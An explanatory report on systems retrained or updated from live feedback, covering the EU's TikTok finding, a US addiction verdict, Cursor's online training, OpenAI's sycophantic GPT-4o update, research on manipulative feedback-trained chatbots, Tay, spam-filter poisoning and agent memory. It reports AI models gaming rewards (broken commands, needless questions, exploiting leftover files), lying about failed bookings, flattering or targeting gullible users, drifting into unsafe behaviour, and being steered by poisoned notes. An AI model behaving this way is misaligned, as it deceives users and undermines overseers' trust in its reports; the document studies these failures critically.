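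The Commission's preliminary view is that it doesn't work well enough. Officials also said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the press release, which attributes this to the algorithm giving viewing time priority over a user's request to see less of something. For example, suppose a feed ranks videos by predicted viewing time and subtracts 10 seconds for a theme the user has rejected. If the user has rejected dieting, a dieting video with a prediction of 40 seconds drops to 30 but still ranks above a cooking video at 25.

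The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. A ban on using viewing time suits a system that keeps changing because it would apply to every later version, whereas an order to correct the current weights could be out of date within minutes.

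It is less certain that these changes would protect people. Users would still get more of what they like or comment on, and someone with an eating disorder may well ask for dieting videos. Relying on stated preferences also had a drawback in Milli and colleagues' Twitter study, because it tended to filter out the other political side.

### TikTok's reply and the possible fine

In a statement quoted in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026), TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and a distortion of the platform's architecture, and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The statement doesn't identify a specific error. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't tune their systems to pass. That is a sensible precaution, but for now outsiders can't verify the Commission's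 finding that the button stops working.

If the Commission confirms its view, it can order changes and impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum depends on whose turnover counts. Negreiro and Anaç cite an estimate of more than 30 billion euros for TikTok in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about 1.8 billion euros. AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) refers to the turnover of ByteDance, the parent company. ByteDance reportedly hoped for as much as 186 billion dollars in 2025, which would put the maximum at about 11 billion dollars.

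None of this is final. On 30 November a post by the European Commission (2026) still described TikTok as "preliminarily found in breach", and TikTok could challenge an eventual decision in the EU's courts. The Commission is separately investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram. In September it proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement when recommending content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation directly inspired that provision.

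### The Los Angeles verdict

In the American case, one user, K.G.M., sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, claiming that using social media as a teenager had led to addiction, anxiety, depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. K.G.M., who was 20 at the time of the verdict, testified that she had started using social media when she was as young as six. TikTok and Snap settled on undisclosed terms, according to So (2026), in *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*.

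Her lawyers argued that the services were defectively designed, because the companies had built features such as infinite scroll to make young people dependent on them. This theory is partly a way to avoid Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which generally protects online companies from liability for what other people post. If the harm comes from the design, the plaintiff doesn't have to hold the company responsible for any particular post.

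After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that their negligence had played a large part in harming the plaintiff. On 25 March 2026 it awarded her 3 million dollars in compensation, 70 per cent from Meta and 30 per cent from YouTube, as *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) reported. It also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, so it added 3 million dollars in punitive damages, split in roughly the same proportions.

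A Meta spokesperson said that teenagers' mental health problems could not be traced to one app. YouTube argued that it was not a social media platform. In later court papers, it said that an attack on likes, notifications and curated feeds was an attack on speech, and that no evidence showed it had continued despite believing its service was harming young people. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta argued under Section 230 that K.G.M. had been addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms themselves.

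Meta's argument is serious, because infinite scroll wouldn't hook anyone without videos worth watching. But it doesn't refute the design theory, because the same videos can affect a person differently depending on how many the feed shows, in what order, and whether it ever ends.

In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. Meta filed notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July, so the American result isn't final either. In August, a federal appeals court ruled in separate litigation that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but not an immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Companies that raise the defence may therefore still face a trial.

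Six million dollars is trivial for either company. The case matters more as a bellwether, a test case that lawyers use to judge what similar claims are worth, though one jury's verdict doesn't bind another. But in November a California appeals court declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against the same group of companies, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

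### What each side has to prove

The Commission has to show that TikTok assessed a risk inadequately, or that its safeguards were not reasonable, proportionate and effective. It doesn't have to identify an injured user, so a platform could break the law before anyone could prove that it had made a particular person ill. The Commission can rely on TikTok's own documents, expert opinion and tests of what the feed shows.

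K.G.M. had to prove that the companies failed to take reasonable care and that this failure harmed her. California courts usually ask whether the negligence was more likely than not a "substantial factor" in the harm, though it need not be the only cause. If she won, she could receive money, which the Commission can't award to users. Punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

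In both cases the accusation concerns choices that last through many updates, such as counting viewing time as interest or letting the feed run without end. A Commission official said of the TikTok tests that investigators "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". An operator therefore can't defend itself by saying that the model has changed since the harm, or that nobody saved the weights. ByteDance's engineers found that saving one copy a day was enough for the recommender they described, so an accusation that depended on the exact version might never get started.

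The approach works less well when the harm comes from a single update. If a faulty update promoted self-harm videos for three hours, the system's lasting design might still look reasonable. An investigator would need a record of what changed and who was shown the videos.

The missing model versions also matter when a court asks what would have happened to a user under a different design. Her viewing history, if it survives, can show which videos she saw. To find out what a safer feed would have shown her, an expert would have to rerun the old model with the old videos, and even then could only guess how she would have reacted. K.G.M.'s use of social media went back as far as 14 years and involved at least four companies. The jury's 70 to 30 split of responsibility between Meta and YouTube is a judgement, because nobody can measure how much each company contributed to her depression.

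Platforms can measure average effects much better, because they run controlled experiments on their own users. Martin describes a TikTok experiment that has become part of a dispute over the death of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg, he was in a control group of about 10 per cent of users from whom TikTok had withheld changes designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. American senators demanded answers from the company in August 2026. The version of the service a person had matters in this case, and TikTok's records of the experiment identify it.

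But even a perfect experiment of this kind can give only the probability that the feed caused a particular person's illness. Suppose 30 in every 10,000 teenagers develop an eating disorder with the ordinary feed, and 20 in 10,000 with the safeguard. If the safeguard never causes a case itself, it would have prevented 10 of the 30. Across millions of users, the company would be responsible for a great deal of illness, yet without other evidence, the chance that the safeguard would have prevented any particular one of the 30 cases is only one in three. The legal test is "more likely than not", and to meet it from these rates alone, the ordinary feed would have to more than double the rate of illness. A jury can also consider the details of a person's life, which may make the feed a much more or much less likely cause than the average suggests.

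## Cursor's coding model, retrained on its users every five hours

Programmers usually delete code that doesn't work, so their reactions should be a better measure of the code's quality than watch time is of a video's. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its own language models on these reactions. The larger of them, Composer, is an agent that reads a user's files, runs commands and edits code on request. In 2026 Cursor was releasing new versions of Composer as often as every five hours, while most makers of language models release one every few months.

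It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle continues under SpaceX, which completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (Cursor, 2026). In July, Moon (2026) had already reported on the first model that the two companies trained together, in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. By November, the model menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok and no longer listed Composer. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) attributes that model's gains to a larger base model and a longer training run on harder tasks.

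### An autocomplete model that learned when to show nothing

Cursor first tried the method on Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next action. Tab runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. If Tab shows a suggestion, the user can accept it by pressing the Tab key.

Wrong suggestions break a programmer's concentration, so the model should show nothing when it can't tell what comes next. A separate filter can block suggestions in those cases. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that GitHub's rival Copilot had a filter in 2022 that used 11 features to score each situation and skipped the suggestion if the score was below 15 per cent. Cursor chose instead to train Tab itself to withhold suggestions, using reinforcement learning.

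In Cursor's simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so showing it is better than showing nothing only when p is above 25 per cent. Training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely and the others less likely, which produces this cutoff without anyone having to give the model a value for p. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.

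The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore. If the old acceptance rate was 30 per cent, for example, users would have rejected about 49 suggestions for every 70 they rejected before.

### Why the data should come from the current model

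ByteDance's engineers wanted fast updates because viewers' interests change. Cursor wanted them because its own model changes. The training method, called a policy gradient, rests on this formula:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s; θ) ]

J is the average reward of a model with weights θ. Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the action the model takes, and π is the probability that it takes that action. The term ∇ log π gives the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. Multiplying it by the reward R makes actions that went well more likely and those that went badly less likely, and E averages over many cases.

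The average has to cover actions taken by the model with weights θ. After one update the weights are different, and the existing data come from the previous model. An engineer can correct for this by counting an action more heavily if the new model would take it more often than the old one did, but the correction becomes noisier as the two models diverge, and it can't provide data on actions that the old model never tried.

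Training on stale data can also take a good change too far. If Tab makes too few suggestions in Python files, its data will favour making more, and one update may be enough to fix the problem. Five more updates on the same data would keep increasing the number of suggestions, to the point of annoying users. Developers can avoid this by releasing the updated model and collecting new data on how users react before training it again. For Tab, this took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours.

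### From a user's reaction to a new Composer

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026, describes the longer cycle for Composer. Cursor deploys a checkpoint, and the editor records how people respond to its work. Each cycle gathers billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Cursor's software converts the responses into rewards, and a training program uses them to update all the weights. Cursor then runs the new version through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If there is no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

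Cursor's method is very fast periodic retraining, though the company calls it real-time reinforcement learning. Each cycle produces a candidate model that Cursor can reject if it fails the tests. ByteDance's published design for Monolith has no such check. But Cursor's tests have to fit into a five-hour cycle, so they can't be very thorough.

Cursor keeps the reward secret. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said only that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about the model's output.

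Jackson and colleagues report a live test in which some users got a version of Composer 1.5 improved by this method. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. They give no starting rates, number of users or length of test. If one reply in ten had drawn a dissatisfied message before, users would now send about one fewer such message in every 320 replies. That gain is small, but a company that releases several versions a day could accumulate many like it. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewards, so the improvements show that the training hit its target but are weaker evidence that the code got better.

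Most of Composer's training still took place in simulated coding sessions. Cassano explained that the model has to be good before live training can begin, because people won't use a bad model and without users there is no feedback. A simulation can also give the model 16 or even 128 attempts at the same task. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the results show that the task is fairly easy for this model and that the four failures were worse than usual. A real user asks only once, so a success may mean that the model did well or merely that the task was easy. This is one reason live training needs so much data. Bad attempts in the live product also waste customers' time, not just computing time.

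For now, Composer usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cassano expects the interval between updates will have to grow as the model takes on longer jobs. Users will then judge finished work instead of single edits, which should make each judgement more informative, but the judgements will be fewer and arrive later.

### Two flaws in Composer's reward

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what its designers wanted. Jackson and colleagues found two cases of it in Composer's live training.

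Composer works by calling tools. It writes a command in a fixed format, and the editor carries it out, for example by opening a file. A command with a mistake does nothing. At first Cursor discarded examples with broken commands from the training data. Composer then learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose, for illustration, that a success scores 1 and a failure −1. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. A broken command scores 0, because the example disappears from the data. Breaking the command therefore gives the model a higher average score whenever p is below one half. With a 30 per cent chance of success, an honest attempt averages −0.4.

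A model can learn to issue broken commands even if its makers discard the examples that contain them. Failed genuine attempts stay in the data, and each one makes a genuine attempt at that kind of task less likely. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, so other outputs become more likely, and no example in the data penalizes the broken command. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken commands as deliberate, but this process could produce them without any plan by the model.

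The same arithmetic had made Tab useful. Tab earned 0 for showing nothing, which was what Cursor wanted when the user probably wouldn't accept a suggestion. But Composer's users had asked for work and didn't get it.

Cursor fixed the flaw by keeping the broken commands in the data and counting them as failures. In the example, a broken command then scores −1, and an honest attempt can't average less than that. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they noticed the problem.

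The second, subtler flaw was that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It began to respond to risky requests with clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking more questions increased its reward however often it already asked. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor's engineers, who were monitoring that share, noticed the fall and changed the reward until the share stabilised.

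Cursor hasn't published the new formula. It couldn't score every question as a failure, as it had done with broken commands, because Composer would then guess what unclear requests meant. One possibility is a small penalty for each question. If the penalty is 0.2, and success still scores 1 and failure −1, asking scores better than editing only when 2p − 1 is below −0.2, where p is the chance that the edit succeeds. That means a chance below 40 per cent. If the penalty is too low, Composer will ask constantly, and if it is too high, Composer will go back to guessing.

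### Would users notice?

Jackson and colleagues admit that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because it can exploit any fault in the software that collects and scores the data. But they argue that cheating is more likely to be noticed than in a simulation, where it just earns the model a higher score. Real users have work to finish and will object, so each hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

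Their two cases only partly support this. Broken commands and unnecessary questions must have annoyed many users, yet both habits spread while those people were using the product. Their annoyance didn't affect the reward in a way that would have corrected the model. In the second case, engineers tracking a separate statistic made the correction. Jackson and colleagues also say their claim depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, and both hacks arose because it didn't.

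The argument is strongest for faults that a programmer sees at once, such as code that won't run or an edit to the wrong file. Cassano also observed that models sometimes detect a simulated environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production. This supports the argument because training on real work removes the difference between training and production.

It is much weaker for faults that take longer than an hour to appear. For example, Composer might be able to write a login page in two ways: a careful version that works first time in 80 per cent of cases, and a shortcut that works in 90 per cent but lets an attacker in. With the scores used above, the careful version averages 0.6 and the shortcut 0.8, so training favours the shortcut. Checking whether the edit stays in the user's code doesn't help, because people don't remove a security hole they don't know about. If thieves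 later use it to steal customers' records, most of the victims will have had no chance to give feedback because they never used Cursor.

Code that hides an error message or that nobody will be able to maintain in two years may have the same effect. In other cases the user sees what the model has done and likes it. A programmer with a deadline may be glad that an agent weakened a failing test until it passed. Someone proud of a bad design will probably prefer a model that praises it.

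Simulated training is also easier to protect against cheating than Jackson and colleagues suggest. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which an agent removes a feature from a working program and Composer has to rebuild it. In one, the model used a leftover cache file to work out the form of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable version of a program, to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Cursor caught both with automated monitoring tools. A real customer might have welcomed either solution, since they count as cheating only in an exercise meant to teach the model to write the code itself.

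### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. It told people what they wanted to hear, a fault that users had rewarded. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

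OpenAI retrains ChatGPT less often than Cursor retrains its model. It made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each combining many smaller changes that its staff had tested separately. During reinforcement learning, the reward depends on several signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

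OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, along with changes to memory and fresher training data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval counts for a fifth of the reward and quality for the rest, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.74. If approval counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.70. The two score the same when approval counts for a third.

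The update did well in nearly all of OpenAI's checks. Results were generally good on the standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models explicitly discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

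OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial relied on much the same evidence as the new reward, including thumbs-up ratings. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will also do well in a trial that measures approval. Only some expert testers gave a warning, saying the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update.

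The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. The change quickly reduced much of the harm because it didn't require new weights. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old model back first and paying users got it later on Tuesday.

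This rollback was relatively easy because OpenAI had a single recent update to suspect and a good earlier version to restore. Four days passed between the start of the rollout and the start of the rollback. In that time, a company that updates every five hours could release 19 versions, most of them trained on reactions to a model that already had the fault. Its engineers would then have to identify the last good version. In either case, a rollback does not help someone who has already quit a job or cut ties with a relative because the model encouraged it.

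OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception and the like as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions and consider trials with volunteers before release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It now promised to explain even small updates.

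### An earlier warning from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had warned about this kind of training five months earlier in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on the approval of simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The training followed a cycle like Cursor's on a smaller scale. In each round, the researchers trained the model on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then collected new conversations from the updated model.

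They used 128,000 opening situations in four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. In the second, users who were unsure about a harmful act asked for advice. In the third, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. In the fourth, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see that it had.

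Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in every setting. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence and drug use, and the political one agreed with extreme views. The booking chatbot told users that failed bookings had gone through. Users tended to rate it badly when it admitted the error and well when it lied, because they would discover the lie only after the conversation. The same thing could happen with a coding agent that falsely reports success on work the programmer doesn't check.

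Few real people would praise a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users doing so. Those users' backgrounds hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The pattern persisted when the researchers removed the explicit hints of gullibility.

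This would barely change the average approval rate. If 2 per cent of users go from approving half of the replies to approving nine in ten, and everyone else still approves half, overall approval rises from 50 to 50.8 per cent, which a company running a trial would see as a slight improvement. OpenAI's update flattered people so widely that the company recognised the problem within days. A model that flattered only the most suggestible 2 per cent of ChatGPT's users would have affected 10 million people a week and might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

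Standard public tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reliably reveal the problem either. Even the models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as the original, and the therapy model trained with 2 per cent of such users showed no difference.

Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round improved the models' scores on the safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75 per cent of the data. Having a second language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and switched to a deception that was harder to detect. It tried to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

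The study's main weakness is that its users were programs, which the researchers had instructed to reward bad behaviour in some settings. It is not known how many real people give such feedback or how reliably a model could identify them. The researchers also found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights. They cite an experiment with real people by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human ratings made models better at convincing the raters that wrong answers were right.

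OpenAI's update has since shown that approval ratings can help make a widely used chatbot sycophantic. Cursor's broken commands have shown that a model can learn to exploit a failure that its feedback doesn't record. Neither company has reported its model targeting a vulnerable minority of users. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for such behaviour by inspecting the model's replies in the kinds of conversation it was trained on, because other test questions may lack the cues that trigger it. Only the company that trained the model can do this, because nobody else has the conversations.

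## Microsoft's Tay and today's personal agents: systems that strangers can teach

In March 2016, some of the people who talked to Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter, were deliberately trying to spoil it, unlike the people whose ratings later pushed ChatGPT towards flattery. Engineers call it data poisoning when someone feeds a system false or hostile data so that it learns the wrong thing. Personal agents in 2026 are more exposed to it than most chatbots because they read messages from strangers, keep notes on what they read and act in their owners' names.

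### Tay's day on Twitter

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search team launched Tay on 23 March 2016, according to Vanian's *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). Tay imitated a good-natured young American woman. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Some 40 million people were already using XiaoIce, Microsoft's chatbot in China, and the company wanted to see whether a similar one would appeal to Americans. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that staff had built in filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot before release.

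Tay was posting racist and sexist abuse within hours, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. That Friday Lee apologised, blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability Microsoft had overlooked, and accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing it. On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing it. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the bot posted about drugs before the company shut it down again.

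### What Tay learned and what it only repeated

Users discovered that Tay would post whatever they told it to repeat. Many of its worst posts were produced this way, which requires no learning. Microsoft could have stopped them by removing that ability or filtering outgoing posts more strictly.

Other posts were harder to explain. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that Tay began by parroting people and later produced offensive remarks of its own. For example, when somebody asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler.

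An insult that nobody dictated to Tay doesn't prove that the bot learned from its abusers, because it might have come from the public data Microsoft used to build the bot before launch. Alternatively, the software might have stored users' phrases and reused them in replies to other people, or adjusted its weights to new conversations. Each case would need a different repair: cleaning the original data, deleting the stored phrases or restoring an earlier checkpoint. Microsoft never said which it needed. The BBC's Dave Lee noted at the time, in *Tay*, that the apology didn't explain what the vulnerability was.

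The promise on the website doesn't settle the matter either. Microsoft also wrote there that the experience could become "more personalized for you", and software can do that by keeping notes on each user. So the record doesn't fully support the usual story that Twitter users taught an AI to be racist in a day. We do know that Tay took suggestions from anyone and posted the results publicly, with only automatic filters in between.

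### How 1 per cent of the mail can ruin a spam filter

Data poisoning is much better documented in spam filters. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a filter that learns from mail already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. They showed that an attacker who controls 1 per cent of the training messages can make the filter useless.

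So little is enough because of how the filter calculates its scores. Apart from some refinements, SpamBayes gives each word a score of s ÷ (s + h), where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. A score near 1 suggests spam, and the filter combines the scores of all the words in a message.

Suppose the training mail consists of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages. The word "plumber" appears in 20 of the legitimate messages and no spam, so it scores 0. An attacker then sends 100 junk messages, about 1 per cent of the total, each containing "plumber" among many other ordinary words. The word now appears in 100 of 5,100 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.83. A common word is much harder to shift. If "thanks" appears in 1,000 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, the attack raises its score only from 0.05 to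 0.13. But most of the words that distinguish one message from another are rare, so after the attack a legitimate message from a plumber looks like spam.

This works even when users label every message correctly, because the hostile messages really are spam. Nelson and colleagues also demonstrated a focused version, in which someone who knows roughly what a particular email will contain trains the filter to block it. A dishonest bidder for a contract might use this to keep a rival's offer from arriving.

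One of their two defences tests each message before the filter learns from it. The software trains the filter with and without the message, compares the results on mail that is already correctly labelled, and rejects the message if it makes the results much worse. The other defence adjusts the cutoffs between spam and legitimate mail to fit the data, so if an attack raises every message's score, the cutoffs rise too. Each defence stopped some attacks but not all.

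Testing each message takes extra computing and a sample of mail that the attacker hasn't touched. It may also miss an attack meant to block one particular future email, because such an attack needn't visibly worsen the filter's results on the sample. Even so, a spam filter is easy to defend this way because anyone can count the emails it misclassifies, whereas a personal agent's notes, such as one about its owner's sister, are much harder to score.

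### What Muse and dots keep

Meta launched its agent, Muse, for American adults on 8 September 2026. Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports that it can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its owner. OpenAI followed on 29 September with agents called dots. *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch announcement, describes an agent that runs on GPT-6 Astra, works around the clock on its own cloud computer, connects to more than 4,000 apps and learns continually from feedback. In December, OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide, as announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. One example in that announcement is a dot that detects a price cut on a television its owner has just bought and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

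Muse also learns from conversations, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, and much of this learning consists of writing files. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined the agent's internal instructions. Every hour, Muse updates pages on its owner and the people in the owner's chats and email, recording how they met, what they argue about and who sides with whom. Every night, it analyses the day's conversations. It tries to infer goals its owner hasn't stated and notes which prompts work, as in the sample entry "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". Meta didn't dispute these findings.

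Muse's owners can open the files in a file browser or export them, which is more than most recommenders allow. However, the files also describe people who don't use Muse and can't check what is written about them for mistakes.

Meta told TIME that an owner can always tell Muse to "forget" something, but the message that contained the information may remain in the chat, and Muse is under internal instructions not to mention this. If the agent later rereads the chat, it could write the deleted note again.

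ChatGPT has a similar gap, although dots may handle their own notes differently. According to OpenAI's help page, the option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete its source. Another option deletes the information shown in the memory summary and turns memory off, but leaves past chats in place. The summary may not include everything that memory can draw on. Since April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming has also composed ChatGPT's memory from many past conversations.

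Going by both companies' accounts, every owner's agent could run on the same weights. Conversations can still change the weights more slowly, through periodic retraining. Barrett reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026) that most major chatbots are trained on consumers' conversations unless people opt out. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, users decide whether the company trains on their data.

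Lessons from one Muse owner can reach the others in another way. Muse's instructions describe agents on many machines that "teach each other through shared lessons", after removing names and other identifying details. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole and doesn't pass them directly between agents. It didn't say whether they end up in the weights, in the instructions or only in reports to its engineers. Removing names protects privacy but doesn't filter out false lessons. If a large group of users deliberately taught their agents the same false lesson, Meta would need some way to recognise it, which is roughly the problem Microsoft had with Tay.

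### How a note changes what a frozen model does

An agent's stored notes become part of the model's input, so a new note can change the agent's behaviour as surely as new weights can, but only for the owner of those notes.

Suppose an advertising email describes its reader as a loyal customer of a certain travel agency. The agent summarises the inbox that night and notes that its owner prefers this agency. A month later the owner asks for a flight to Lisbon, and the agent retrieves the note and books through the agency at a higher price. At the next nightly analysis, the booking looks like further evidence of the preference, although the false note caused it.

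Such a note is hard to catch because, by the time it matters, the email is a month old and the summary may no longer show that a stranger was the source. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts, and Custom Rules that owners can set. The check should help when an action is clearly not what the owner wants. It is less likely to stop the Lisbon booking, because the owner did ask for a flight and the agent's notes support the choice of agency.

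A note can also do harm without being false or hostile. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. Much of the useful material in the field then began to appear as preprints and company reports, and for months the tool left it out without any error message. Illingworth found the problem only after colleagues kept sending papers that the tool should have caught. Drift affected this written rule in the same way as it affects a model's weights.

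### Agents that became less safe

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how an agent's safety changes as it gathers experience. They studied changes to its model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

In one memory experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and wrote down the strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with those strategies included in its input. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, although its weights hadn't changed and no attacker had supplied any of the strategies. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience. Or a long text about getting code to work may simply make the model more likely to write code, whatever the strategies are. The remedy would depend on which explanation is right.

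In another experiment, researchers gave seven language models invented histories of past jobs in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each history, good feedback had favoured an action that would be wrong in the new case. In the medical example, an agent whose reassuring replies had been well received offered reassurance and breathing exercises to someone who had been shot. The models chose a harmful action in 71.8 per cent of cases on average with these histories, and in none without them. The researchers wrote the histories to be misleading, so the figure measures how easily bad experience can mislead an agent, not how often agents will have it.

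In a longer simulation, an agent developed a bad habit that the researchers hadn't scripted. It handled 100 rounds of customer service, and the researchers gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. It stayed safe until round 60, when its safety abruptly collapsed. In the preceding ten rounds it had refunded a customer who made an unreasonable request, received a high rating and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. The agent drew this bad lesson from approval without any training, whereas OpenAI had to release a new version of GPT-4o before users' approval could make it more sycophantic.

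Shao and colleagues found that safety declined gradually over 200 training steps in models that train themselves by changing their own weights. A weekly test might catch a decline like that in time. But an operator would have to retest after every important experience to catch a collapse like the refund agent's, and it isn't obvious beforehand which experiences will be important.

Agents can also write a small program for one task, save it and use it again, and these saved tools caused different problems. The researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks in which the second task was similar to the first but more sensitive. Averaged over eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time. In slightly more than half of these failures, the saved tool was faulty. In the rest, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without the checks the new task needed. Some of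 these failures probably come from ordinary careless programming, which would happen with new tools too.

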